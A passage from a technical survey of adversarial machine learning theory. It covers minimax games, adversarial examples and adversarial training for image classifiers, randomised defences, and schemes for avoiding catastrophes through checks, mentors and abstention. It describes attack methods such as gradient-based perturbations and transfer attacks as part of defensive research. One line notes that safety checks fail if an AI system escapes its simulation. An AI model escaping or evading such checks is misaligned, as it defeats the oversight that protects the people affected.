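$$\frac1T\sum_t\ell(w_t,x_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t\ell(w,x_t)+\frac{R_T}T .$$

Averaging over the random inputs replaces each $x_t$ by the distribution $f(w_t)$. So no single hypothesis beats the mixture by more than $R_T/T$ on average, on the data that the adversary produces in response to hypotheses drawn from the mixture. The proof works for any $f$. It requires an algorithm that has low regret even if the adversary sees $w_t$ before choosing $x_t$, which is possible when the losses are convex. The adversary here reacts to the hypothesis that the learner has drawn, so the learner doesn't have to keep its draw secret.

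Suppose the target is 1 when the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Ordinary retraining then produces forecasts that alternate between 0 and 1. If the learner instead retrains on all targets so far, its forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, approaching the optimal forecast of 0.5. For squared error on $[0,1]$, Farina and Perdomo's bound for this method is $(1+\ln T)/T$, or about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds.

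The mixture's loss on the data the adversary chooses in response to it is at most the sup-inf value plus $R_T/T$, by the same reasoning as for a fixed point. If $f$ always returns the worst input, the bound covers all inputs by the reasoning for Hedge, and the adversary doesn't need to be softened. Because the loss is convex, this bound also holds for the single hypothesis $\frac1T\sum_tw_t$.

When the adversary follows other rules, a learner can have low regret and still have a needlessly high loss. *Equilibria in adversarial supervised learning* suggests that in some applications it is enough to have no regret compared with other hypotheses. In the bank example, a learner that retrains on all targets so far also ends up forecasting near 0.5, where half of the targets are 1. On those targets, always forecasting 0 would have given an average loss of 0.5, compared with the learner's 0.25,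 so the learner has no regret relative to that forecast. But if it had forecast 0 from the start, only a tenth of the targets would have been 1, and its average loss would have been 0.1.

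## Classifiers attacked by small changes to the input

An attacker can often make a neural network mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice. Simple visible changes can also work. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, mention a yellow sticker that made a network misread a stop sign. The attacker responds to the classifier with the most damaging change it can find, but it does not choose the original images and can alter each one only a little.

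### A fixed distribution and a small radius

Let $D$ be a fixed distribution of labelled examples $(x,y)$. The adversary sees each example and may replace $x$ by any $x'$ within distance $r$, while the label stays $y$. For images, researchers often measure distance by the largest change in any pixel, and a common radius is $8/255$, about 3% of the brightness scale. The *adversarial risk* of a learner's mixture $Q$ is

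$$R_r(Q)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\ell(h,x',y).$$

An adversary who can choose any input would also pick the example, so the average over $D$ would become another supremum. Low adversarial risk therefore does not protect against such an adversary. Suppose a classifier can be fooled near just one of 1,000 equally likely images. The adversarial risk is 0.001, but an attacker who finds that image and submits it every time causes a loss of 1.

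Because the label stays with the original example, a large radius can make errors unavoidable. If a positive and a negative example can move to the same point, every classifier misclassifies one of them there. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) points out that zero adversarial risk is possible only if the two classes are at least $2r$ apart.

Now let the adversary commit first. It decides how to move every example, possibly at random, and this turns $D$ into a new distribution $P$. Let $\mathcal A_r(D)$ be the set of all distributions that it can produce by moving each example at most $r$. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, prove that $R_r(Q)$ equals the highest expected loss of $Q$ over $\mathcal A_r(D)$. The game is therefore the familiar one with a restricted adversary, and its sup-inf value is

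$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal A_r(D)}\;\inf_{h\in H}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell(h,x,y).$$

To find it, one searches the transported distributions for the one on which the best hypothesis does worst.

Meunier and colleagues give a case in which half of the examples are negative and lie at 0, and the other half are positive and split equally between $-1$ and 1. The adversary can move each example by at most 1. The learner has two hypotheses: $h_1$ labels $x$ positive if $x<-1/2$, and $h_2$ labels $x$ positive if $x>1/2$. Each misclassifies a quarter of the examples without an attack and all of them under attack. Against $h_1$, for instance, the adversary moves the negative examples to $-1$ and the positive ones at $-1$ to 0, and $h_1$ already misclassifies the positive examples at 1.

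The uniform mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ still misclassifies every positive example under attack, because both hypotheses label 0 negative. The adversary can move a negative example to $-1$ or to 1, but either move makes only one of the two hypotheses wrong. The adversarial risk is therefore $1/2+1/4=3/4$.

If the adversary commits first and always moves the negative examples to 1, the learner chooses $h_1$ and errs only on the positive half. The adversary does better by sending half of the negative examples to each side. Both hypotheses then have error 3/4, so the sup-inf and inf-sup values are equal.

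### When the order of moves makes no difference

Meunier and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for randomised learners whenever the loss is bounded and *upper semicontinuous* in the input. Upper semicontinuity, the reverse of lower semicontinuity, allows the loss to jump up in the limit but not to drop. The result holds for any data distribution, and $H$ doesn't have to be compact.

In the larger-number game, an adversary could push its probability towards infinity. Here each example moves at most $r$, so $\mathcal A_r(D)$ is compact for inputs described by finitely many numbers, and the adversary always has a best distribution. The learner has a best mixture if, as before, $H$ is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights. If a score of zero counts as an error, the 0-1 loss of a network with continuous activations satisfies the condition on inputs but usually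 not the one on weights, so a best mixture may not exist.

With two labels and no restriction on $H$, the learner doesn't have to randomise. Pydi and Jog show that the game then has an equilibrium between one fixed classifier and one transported distribution. The loss at this equilibrium is the error of the best classifier for the transported distribution, which the adversary chooses to make that error as large as the radius permits.

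Pairing the examples gives another way to find this value. The adversary pairs positive examples with negative ones at most $2r$ away and moves both members of each pair to their midpoint. Every classifier misclassifies one member of each pair, so its error is at least half the total probability of the paired examples. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, show that finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem that determines the lowest possible adversarial risk.

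In the example, the adversary can pair all the examples, so the value is 1/2 if the learner may use any classifier. Labelling everything negative achieves this, better than the mixture's 3/4. With $r=0.4$, no positive example is within 0.8 of a negative one, and a classifier that labels inputs positive only outside the interval from $-1/2$ to $1/2$ makes no errors under attack.

### When randomising helps

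*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict this. It proves that for every deterministic classifier some mixture does better, including with two labels and hardly any restriction on $H$. The results differ because its adversary is penalized for moving examples, which can reflect, for instance, a limit on queries or the risk of detection.

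Suppose the adversary incurs a penalty of 0.2 for each example it moves, and the learner uses a classifier $h_1$. The adversary moves every correctly classified example within $r$ of the decision boundary to the other side, for a net gain of 0.8 per example. The strip within $r$ of the boundary now contains only negative examples on its positive side and only positive examples on its negative side. The learner's best reply, $h_2$, reverses $h_1$'s predictions throughout the strip. But the attack on $h_1$ is not the best attack on $h_2$, so the two players never settle on a pair of fixed choices.

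Now let the learner play $h_1$ with probability 0.9 and $h_2$ with probability 0.1. If the adversary moves a positive example from the strip across the boundary, only $h_1$ is wrong, and the net gain is $0.9-0.2=0.7$. If it leaves the example in place, only $h_2$ is wrong, and the gain is 0.1. Examples that start farther from the boundary can at best be moved into a strip where only $h_2$ is wrong, and the gain of 0.1 is less than the penalty for moving them. The adversary's maximum net gain therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

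Without a penalty, the adversary would attack those farther examples too. Randomising then has no advantage if there are two labels and the learner may use any classifier. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under these conditions, for every randomised classifier some deterministic one does at least as well.

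1. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the mixture labels $x$ positive. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that answers "positive" when $p(x)>t$.
2. Draw $t$ uniformly. The adversary can fool this classifier on a negative example if some $x'$ within reach has $p(x')>t$. This happens with probability $\sup p(x')$, which is the mixture's loss on the same example under attack.
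3. The same reasoning with $1-p$ covers positive examples. The average adversarial risk over all thresholds therefore equals the mixture's risk, and at least one threshold does no worse than the average.

In the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$, $p(x)$ is 1/2 outside the interval from $-1/2$ to $1/2$ and 0 inside it. Thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier with adversarial risk 1, and the others give one that labels everything negative and has risk 1/2. The average is 3/4, as expected. The argument fails if moves are penalized, because an adversary who knows $t$ is penalized only for moves that succeed, while against the mixture it is also penalized for moves that may fail.

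For a finite mixture, the threshold classifier is a weighted vote with a suitable cut-off. This vote may lie outside $H$, and then randomising can help a learner who has to stay inside. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact formula for the benefit:

$$R_r(Q)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,R_r(h)-\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,g(x,y).$$

The quantity $g(x,y)$ is the total probability of the hypotheses that the adversary can fool on the example when it may use a different change for each, minus the largest total probability that it can fool with a single change. In Meunier and colleagues' example, $g$ is $1-1/2=1/2$ on the negative examples and 0 on the positive ones. The mixture lowers the risk by the average of $g$, which is 1/4.

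By the formula, mixing classifiers with the same weak points does not help, and a mixture can be worse than its best member if the others are much weaker. In another example by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, every linear classifier has adversarial risk at least 1/3, while an equal mixture of two linear classifiers has risk 1/4. They also prove that randomising over $H$ does not help if the positive regions of classifiers in $H$ are closed under unions and intersections, since every vote among those classifiers then belongs to $H$.

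With more than two labels, randomising can again lower the risk, even when the learner may use any classifier. Put three equally likely examples with three different labels at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and let $r=0.55$. The attacker can move any two examples to a common point, but not all three. To protect one example, a deterministic classifier must give that example's label to every point the attacker can move it to. Those points include some that the attacker can also reach from each of the other two examples, so the classifier protects at most one example and its risk is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can choose between the two possible labels with equal probability wherever two examples can meet, which reduces the risk to 1/2. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*,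 study discrete distributions like this one and conclude that randomisation can be crucial with several labels.

To give consistent answers, a learner can also take a vote over a fixed set of random draws, as with sparse mixtures. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that the number of draws again needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of the adversary's options.

### Surrogate losses and attacks that transfer

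Minimising the number of classification errors is computationally intractable in general, so developers train networks on a *surrogate* loss instead. The network computes a score $f(x)$, whose sign is the predicted label. The loss is $\phi(f(x))$ for positive examples and $\phi(-f(x))$ for negative ones, where $\phi$ is a decreasing function such as the exponential loss, $\phi(s)=e^{-s}$.

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that for two labels and any data distribution, the sup and inf can be exchanged for such losses too. The function $\phi$ has to be non-negative, non-increasing and lower semicontinuous, and must approach zero for high scores, but it needn't be convex. The learner doesn't have to randomise, because it may choose any measurable score function (infinite scores included). Both players have optimal strategies. A score function $f^*$ and a transported distribution $P^*$ are both optimal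 exactly when two conditions hold:

- $P^*$ is a most damaging attack on $f^*$;
- almost everywhere on the attacked data, $f^*$ gives the score with the lowest expected loss under $P^*$.

This result is called complementary slackness. The conditions hold for every optimal $f^*$ and every optimal $P^*$, so each optimal attack is a best attack on every optimal classifier.

In the example with points at $-1$, 0 and 1 and radius 1, an optimal attack moves everything to 0. Both labels are equally likely there, so a score of $s$ has expected exponential loss $\frac12e^{-s}+\frac12e^{s}$, which is smallest at $s=0$. Every optimal score function is zero from $-1$ to 1. Only positive examples can move beyond that range, as far as $-2$ and 2, and the score there may take any non-negative value. Optimal classifiers can therefore differ, but this attack causes the same expected loss for all of them.

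Frank and Niles-Weed think this may explain *transfer attacks*, in which an image altered to fool one network also fools another. If a network comes close to the lowest possible adversarial risk, an optimal attack should work on it even if the attacker has never seen the network. On this view, adversarial examples are a property of the data and not of a particular model. The explanation is plausible for networks that are nearly optimal under attack, but it does little to explain why attacks also transfer between networks trained without an adversary, which are far from that optimum. How to compute the optimal attacks is an open problem.

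Pinot and colleagues' result is less favourable to the attacker. In their game, where moves are penalised and classifiers are deterministic, the sup-inf value is strictly below the inf-sup value. An attack designed to work on any classifier is therefore never as good as one designed for the classifier at hand.

A low surrogate loss under attack doesn't guarantee few errors. Suppose that in the example the score is $-0.01$ at 0 and 0.01 at $-1$ and 1, and stays within this range elsewhere. The adversary moves negative examples to 1 and positive ones to 0, which makes the exponential loss $e^{0.01}$, or about 1.01, close to the minimum of 1. But the classifier is wrong on every example, whereas labelling everything negative would be wrong on only half. Laurent Meunier and others showed in 2022 that a family of commonly used surrogates has this defect.

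### Adversarial training

Developers use an approximate version of the game, called *adversarial training*. It repeats three steps on small batches of training images.

1. Compute how the network's loss changes with each pixel, and change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it.
2. If the image is now more than $r$ away from the original, project it back to within the radius. Repeat both steps a fixed number of times, often 10 or 20.
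3. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss on the altered images.

The first two steps, known as projected gradient descent (PGD) even though they increase the loss here, replace the supremum, and a single network replaces the mixture. The duality theorems then no longer apply.

The search in the first two steps can stop at a local maximum and miss a much more damaging image nearby. Meunier and colleagues note that finding the worst change exactly is usually NP-hard. In the third step, the learner moves towards better weights but doesn't find the best response. It also keeps only one network, and since the loss isn't convex in the weights, that network may do much worse than the best mixture. Finally, the theorems concern the true distribution $D$, but the developer has only a sample from it.

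Meunier and colleagues repair part of this for a fixed list of $L$ networks. Their algorithm adjusts only the probabilities in the mixture, and if its estimates of the networks' losses under a worst attack are within $\delta$, its best mixture after $T$ rounds is within

$$2\delta+2\sqrt{L/T}$$

of optimal on the training sample, for losses up to 1. With ten networks and $\delta=0$, this takes 16,000 rounds to guarantee an error of 0.05. The bound for Hedge needs only 461, because it depends on $\ln L$.

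They also try to avoid the search by softening the adversary, as in the fixed-point argument, using a parameter $\tau$ and random points near each image. But their bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{1/\tau}$, which is about 22,000 for $\tau=0.1$ and $10^{43}$ for $\tau=0.01$. A small $\tau$ therefore requires a very large number of random points to keep the bound small, while a large $\tau$ approximates the worst case poorly.

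Adversarial training searches for a new attack every time the weights change. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest improving the network and the attacks together instead, as standard minimax algorithms do with both players' strategies. They see their duality theorem as a justification for such algorithms.

Alternating gradient steps have their own problems, however. In *gradient descent-ascent*, the learner takes gradient steps in its weights to lower the loss, while the adversary takes gradient steps in its input to raise it. Suppose the learner picks a number $w$, the adversary picks a number $x$, and the loss is $wx$. The equilibrium is at $w=x=0$. If both take simultaneous steps of size 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ per round, so after 1,000 rounds they are about 145 times as far away as they started.

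Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization*, describe limit cycles and divergence as a main obstacle to training AI agents this way. The trouble arises where the network's output reacts very sharply to its input. The usual remedy limits this sensitivity in every direction, which makes the network less accurate when nobody attacks it. Mumcu and Yilmaz limit it only in the directions that the adversary's search follows, so they rule out fewer networks. They prove that the search is stable if its step size is at most

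$$\frac{1}{\Lambda\gamma^2+C},$$

where $\gamma$ bounds the sensitivity along the search path, $\Lambda$ describes the curvature of the loss, and $C$ bounds the remaining curvature. With $\Lambda=1$ and $C=0$, reducing $\gamma$ from 10 to 2 raises the permitted step from 0.01 to 0.25. The result is theoretical and covers only the adversary's search, so the learner's own updates may still go round in circles.

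### Accuracy under attack

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under attack. Pinot and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They compared an ordinarily trained network, an adversarially trained network and a mixture of two networks. The mixture uses an adversarially trained network with probability 0.8, and otherwise a second network trained on images altered to fool the first. The attacks ran for 100 steps, five times as many as in training.

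| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88 | 83 | 80 |
| Each pixel changed by at most 0.031 | 0 | 42 | 55 |
| Euclidean distance at most 0.4 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Euclidean distance at most 0.6 | 0 | 47 | 57 |
| Euclidean distance at most 0.8 | 0 | 35 | 53 |

These figures date from 2020, so they don't indicate what the best networks achieve now. Accuracy depends heavily on the attack. The ordinary network falls from 88% to zero, and the adversarially trained one loses 25 percentage points when the permitted distance doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Under the pixel attack on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, adversarial training reached 26% and the mixture reached 40%.

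The mixture's advantage is probably overstated. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first network is as robust as the adversarially trained one in the table, it is right on 35% of images at distance 0.8. Even if the second network is always right, the mixture's accuracy is then at most $0.8\times35+20=48\%$. This is below the reported 53%, so the attack in the experiment was not the strongest available. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that existing methods for building such mixtures are more vulnerable than their inventors claimed.

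Meunier and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on CIFAR-10. They trained mixtures of up to four networks with radius $8/255$ and tested them with a stronger attack. This attack was adapted to mixtures and ran for 100 steps from each of several starting points. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by just over one percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Each figure comes from the better of two runs, and Meunier and colleagues say it is hard to draw precise conclusions.

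A developer can solve the game exactly by limiting both players to short lists of options. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) does this with published attacks and defences, and computes the best mixture of defences by linear programming. The guarantee covers only the attacks on the list. Attacks designed for a particular defence have repeatedly broken defences that held up against a fixed list. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* reports that Florian Tramèr and others defeated thirteen such defences from leading conferences in 2020.

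### Training against hidden states

An adversary can also choose a hidden condition before the learner starts to act, such as an unknown fault in a machine. Ahuja (2026) studies this with the game Battleship in *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*. The adversary places ships on a grid, and the learner fires at one cell at a time, seeing only whether each shot hits or sinks a ship. The loss is the number of shots needed to sink them all. Both players have finitely many deterministic strategies, so von Neumann's theorem applies exactly if the learner may mix all of its strategies.

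The experiments use a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which the theorem does not cover. Ahuja measured the network's *robustness gap*, the average number of shots against a shifted distribution of layouts called Spread minus the average against uniformly random layouts. Including shifted layouts in training reduced the average gap from 10.3 to 3.1 shots with the same training budget. This shows that the learner can prepare for a shift it has seen in training. It does not bound the loss on the worst layout, and the gap can also shrink because the learner gets worse on uniform layouts.

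In a second experiment, the adversary also learned. The two players took turns training, and the learner practised on an equal mix of the adversary's latest layouts and uniform ones. Comparing the learner's results on the two kinds of layout can reveal a weak adversary. The adversary could have chosen uniform layouts, so if the learner needs n fewer shots on the adversary's layouts than on uniform ones, the adversary is at least n shots short of its best response.

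The check is statistically weak because Ahuja used only 100 games on uniform layouts and 50 on the adversary's. For a board of 100 cells, the worst-case bound then allows an error of about 36 shots at 95% confidence, so Ahuja treats the check only as a rough safeguard. The alternating training worked as intended only when the adversary had enough training to find hard layouts.

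## Single errors, catastrophic losses and the option to abstain

A bound on expected loss still allows individual errors, and sometimes one error does lasting harm. Suppose a surgical robot has an expected loss of 0.001 per operation, where a fatal mistake has a loss of 1 and any other outcome has a loss of 0. If operations go wrong independently, the probability of at least one fatal mistake in 1,000 operations is about 63%.

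### An adversary who sees the draw

As the three-by-three example showed, an adversary who sees which hypothesis the learner has drawn can raise the loss from 1/3 to 1. Against such an adversary, randomising has no benefit in any game, because

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\sup_x\ell(h,x)\;\ge\;\inf_h\,\sup_x\ell(h,x),$$

and the right side is what the learner can guarantee with a single hypothesis.

Drawing a new hypothesis for each input prevents this if the learner draws it after the adversary has committed to the input. Even if the adversary knows $Q$ and every earlier draw, the expected loss in the next round is at most 1/3. By Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to rounds that may depend on earlier ones, the learner makes fewer than 394 errors over 1,000 rounds with probability above 99.9%. If the learner keeps one hypothesis throughout, an adversary who can see the errors can force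 at least 998.

Fresh draws don't help if the adversary can predict the random numbers or change the input after the draw. They also do little against an adversary that needs to succeed only once. If it can resubmit the same input ten times, at least one of the ten draws is wrong with probability 98%. Larsen and colleagues' method fixes each answer permanently, which makes resubmitting pointless, but the adversary can still search for an input with a wrong answer. A majority vote that is right on every input avoids all of these problems.

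### Losses with a large range

Most of the bounds so far assume losses between 0 and 1. If losses go up to $M$, we can divide them by $M$, but a permitted error of $\varepsilon$ then becomes $\varepsilon/M$. The number of draws in the sampling bound grows to

$$k>\frac{M^2\ln N}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $M=1{,}000$, the earlier 691 draws for a million inputs and $\varepsilon=0.1$ become 691 million. The number of rounds Hedge needs grows by the same factor. If we instead sample inputs to approximate the adversary's distribution, the number of inputs also grows as $M^2$.

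A learner with expected loss $\varepsilon$ may still incur the loss $M$ with probability $\varepsilon/M$. With $M=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that probability is 1 in 10,000 per input, and the chance of at least one such loss over 10,000 inputs is about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require $\varepsilon=0.001$, for which the formula gives about 7 trillion draws.

The factor $M^2$ is larger than necessary when large losses are rare. If the expected loss is about $\varepsilon$, the variance of the loss is at most about $\varepsilon M$, and on the order of $(M/\varepsilon)\ln N$ draws are enough. But a method that only counts failures on ordinary inputs cannot avoid the factor $M$ entirely. A tester needs about $3/p$ independent trials without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the probability of one is below $p$. If the tolerated probability is $10^{-20}$, that means about $3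 \times 10^{20}$ trials, which is more than anyone can run.

### Looking for catastrophes where they are likely

Testers can do better by choosing their inputs. Suppose the learner has $K$ hypotheses, and hypothesis $i$ earns a reward $R$ between 0 and 1 on each input but causes a catastrophe with probability $C$. Its payoff is

$$R-\frac C\tau,$$

where the *risk tolerance* $\tau$ might be about $10^{-20}$. A catastrophe therefore cancels the rewards from $10^{20}$ perfect rounds. A standard algorithm that draws test inputs from the deployment distribution needs on the order of $1/(\tau\varepsilon)^2$ trials per hypothesis, which is $10^{42}$ for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

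The learner can draw a second set of test inputs from a guess about where catastrophes happen, and weight each result to correct for the difference from the deployment distribution. If the guess never makes a dangerous input more than $a$ times rarer than it is among real catastrophes, the learner can cap each observed penalty at $a(1+\varepsilon)$ without choosing a worse hypothesis. If a hypothesis has an average penalty of at most $1+\varepsilon$, its weighted penalties never reach the cap. If its average penalty is higher, it does worse than a hypothesis with no risk, even after capping.

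For example, a dangerous situation may occur once in a billion ordinary inputs, while testers who understand the system produce it in 1% of their tests. If all catastrophes come from this situation, $a=100$ and the cap is 110. The number of trials per hypothesis falls to about a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method requires a good guess for every hypothesis and assumes the learner knows the deployment distribution.

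### Deciding when to check

An adversary may change the inputs from round to round, so the learner can't do all its testing before deployment. In a model with $T$ rounds, each round goes as follows.

1. The learner announces a distribution over hypotheses and, for each hypothesis, the probability that it will run a check if it draws that one.
2. The adversary sees the distribution over hypotheses and sets the reward and the risk of every hypothesis for this round.
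3. The learner draws a hypothesis and flips a coin to decide whether to check it. In a check, the learner sees the reward and the risk but earns nothing and does no harm. Otherwise it deploys the hypothesis, and the payoff counts but stays hidden.

The learner could run Exp3, but its regret grows with the range of the payoffs, here $10^{20}$. It therefore uses a *surrogate* payoff with a capped penalty:

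$$S=R-\min\Big(\frac C\tau,\,z\Big).$$

The ideal probability of a check is $\min(C/(z\tau),1)$. If the risk is $z\tau$ or more, the learner always checks the hypothesis and never deploys it, so the cap at 1 doesn't affect the rounds in which it deploys a hypothesis. The learner doesn't know $C$ in advance, so it checks at an overestimate of the ideal probability, or at a minimum rate $\gamma$ if $\gamma$ is higher.

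The parameters $z$ and $\gamma$ trade off three terms:

- The learner's capped penalties add up to at most about $T$, since otherwise it would do worse than a risk-free hypothesis. Each is $z$ times the ideal probability of a check, so risk accounts for about $T/z$ checks.
- The minimum rate adds up to $\gamma T$ checks.
- Exp3 has to work from the few checked rounds, which gives a regret of order $z\sqrt T/\gamma$.

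Setting $z=T^{1/6}$ and $\gamma=T^{-1/6}$ makes all three of order $T^{5/6}$. Both the regret and the number of checks therefore grow more slowly than $T$, and neither depends on $\tau$. With a million rounds, $z$ is 10, and the learner checks about 100,000 times, ignoring constants. Every hypothesis it deploys has a risk below $10^{-19}$, so the probability of any catastrophe over the million rounds is below $10^{-13}$, which is a much stronger guarantee than a bound on average loss.

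But the assumptions do much of the work:

- Some hypothesis has no risk in any round.
- The learner's estimates of the checking rate are never too low, and their sum is at most a constant times the sum of the ideal rates.
- A check reveals the exact risk and harms nobody, as in a simulation or a review by human overseers.
- The adversary sets the risks before the learner draws its hypothesis.

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. To check a hypothesis in only a tenth of rounds, the learner must already know that the hypothesis's risk is at most a tenth of $z\tau$, or $10^{-20}$ in the example, and ordinary testing can't establish that. The first assumption is reasonable for a system that can safely do nothing, but not for a self-driving car on a motorway. The third fails if an AI system can escape its simulation and act on the real world.

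### Asking a mentor

The learner does not need risk estimates if it can ask someone what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner with a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI doctor. In each round the learner sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows the action they would take. The adversary may choose each input based on everything that has happened so far.

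The payoff of a round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all $T$ rounds. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. A learner whose payoff is 0.999 in every round has a high average payoff, but over 1,000 rounds its product is only 0.37. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to approach zero, whereas ordinary online learning requires this only of the average regret. The learner never observes the payoffs, since in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

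To learn from the mentor's answers, the learner has to apply them to other inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor takes some action on input $x'$, then taking the same action on $x$ lowers the payoff by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. They call this *local generalisation*.

Asking the mentor questions isn't enough in general if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$. The worst-case regret then approaches 1, so the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. To show this, Plaut and colleagues divide the interval $[0,1]$ into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and which one is safe doesn't depend on the other sections. The wrong action carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section.

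Suppose $L=1$, there are 10,000 sections, and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the probability of surviving all of them is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 0.001%. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that the learner would probably survive, and with 1,000 sections it could ask about every one.

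The result changes if the mentor's policy, the rule that gives an action for each input, comes from a known class that is learnable in the usual sense. Plaut and colleagues require the class to have either finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with a restricted adversary. The restricted adversary picks a distribution for each input, and that distribution can't give any region more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under the uniform distribution.

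Their algorithm for two actions combines two rules. It runs Hedge on a finite list of policies that represents the class, and updates the weights only when it asks a question, which it does at random with a small probability. It also asks whenever the policy it has drawn recommends an action and no earlier input on which the mentor chose that action lies within a distance $r$. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes small, and the second rule limits the risk of each mistake to $Lr$. For inputs described by $n$ numbers, a suitable $r$ gives, up to logarithms and constants,

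$$\text{regret}\;\sim\;T^{-1/(2n+1)},\qquad \text{questions}\;\sim\;T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

Both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor a question approach zero. The learner doesn't have to know $L$ or observe any payoffs. The same regret bound holds if one adds the payoffs instead of multiplying them.

The rates are slow when $n$ is large. For a million rounds and $n=1$, the formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With $n=10$, the regret is 0.52 with 720,000 questions, which is a very weak guarantee. The learner is also only about as safe as its mentor, and a mentor who will eventually cause a catastrophe teaches it to do the same. It remains open whether finite VC dimension is enough when the adversary can choose inputs exactly. Some assumption like local generalisation is unavoidable, because if every departure from the mentor's action were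 fatal, the learner could never make a mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this requirement cannot be met even when the VC dimension is finite and the adversary cannot choose inputs exactly.

### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives the learner only two choices: commit to an existing policy, or abstain. Abstaining always has reward 0. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, and it is positive at the origin, which represents a thoroughly familiar situation. The learner sees a noisy reward only when it commits, so it can't learn by abstaining.

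Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option once, which can be disastrous here. Suppose the reward for committing is $1-L\lVert x\rVert$ and the inputs come from a distribution whose average distance from the origin is infinite. A learner that commits in the first round regardless of the input has infinite expected regret from that round alone.

Caution can also fail to keep regret low. Suppose all inputs in a game of $T$ rounds lie at distance $T$ from the origin, and the reward for committing is either always 1 or always $1-LT$. Committing even once might lose about $LT$, while never committing might forgo a total reward of $T$. If both possibilities are equally likely, the expected regret grows in proportion to $T$ whatever the learner does.

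Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains outside a ball around the origin, which is larger for longer games. Inside the ball, the reward is never below $-L$ times the radius, which caps the loss much as $z$ did in the model with checks. The algorithm divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each cube until the evidence shows that committing there does harm.

If the inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the regret grows more slowly than $T$. This guarantee does not extend to inputs chosen by an adversary. An adversary who sends only inputs far outside the ball can't harm the learner, but can make it abstain every time.

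### Arbitrary test inputs

A learner can make few errors even when an adversary may send any input, if it may reject inputs after seeing them together. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) train a classifier on $n$ labelled examples from a distribution $P$. The correct labelling belongs to a class $H$ of VC dimension $d$. The adversary then takes $n$ new inputs from $P$ and replaces as many as it likes with its own. It knows the classifier, the training data and the learner's algorithm.

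A learner that cannot reject inputs has no defence against an adversary who finds one input the classifier gets wrong and sends it $n$ times. The learner must also see the test inputs before it decides what to reject. Otherwise, the adversary could look for a mistake among the inputs the learner accepts and repeat that input. The later paper *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with proving that unlabelled test inputs are necessary.

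The algorithm, called Rejectron, has three steps.

1. Choose a hypothesis $h$ in $H$ that fits all the training labels.
2. Look for another hypothesis $c$ in $H$ that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ on whatever is left.

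Each repetition rejects more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ repetitions.

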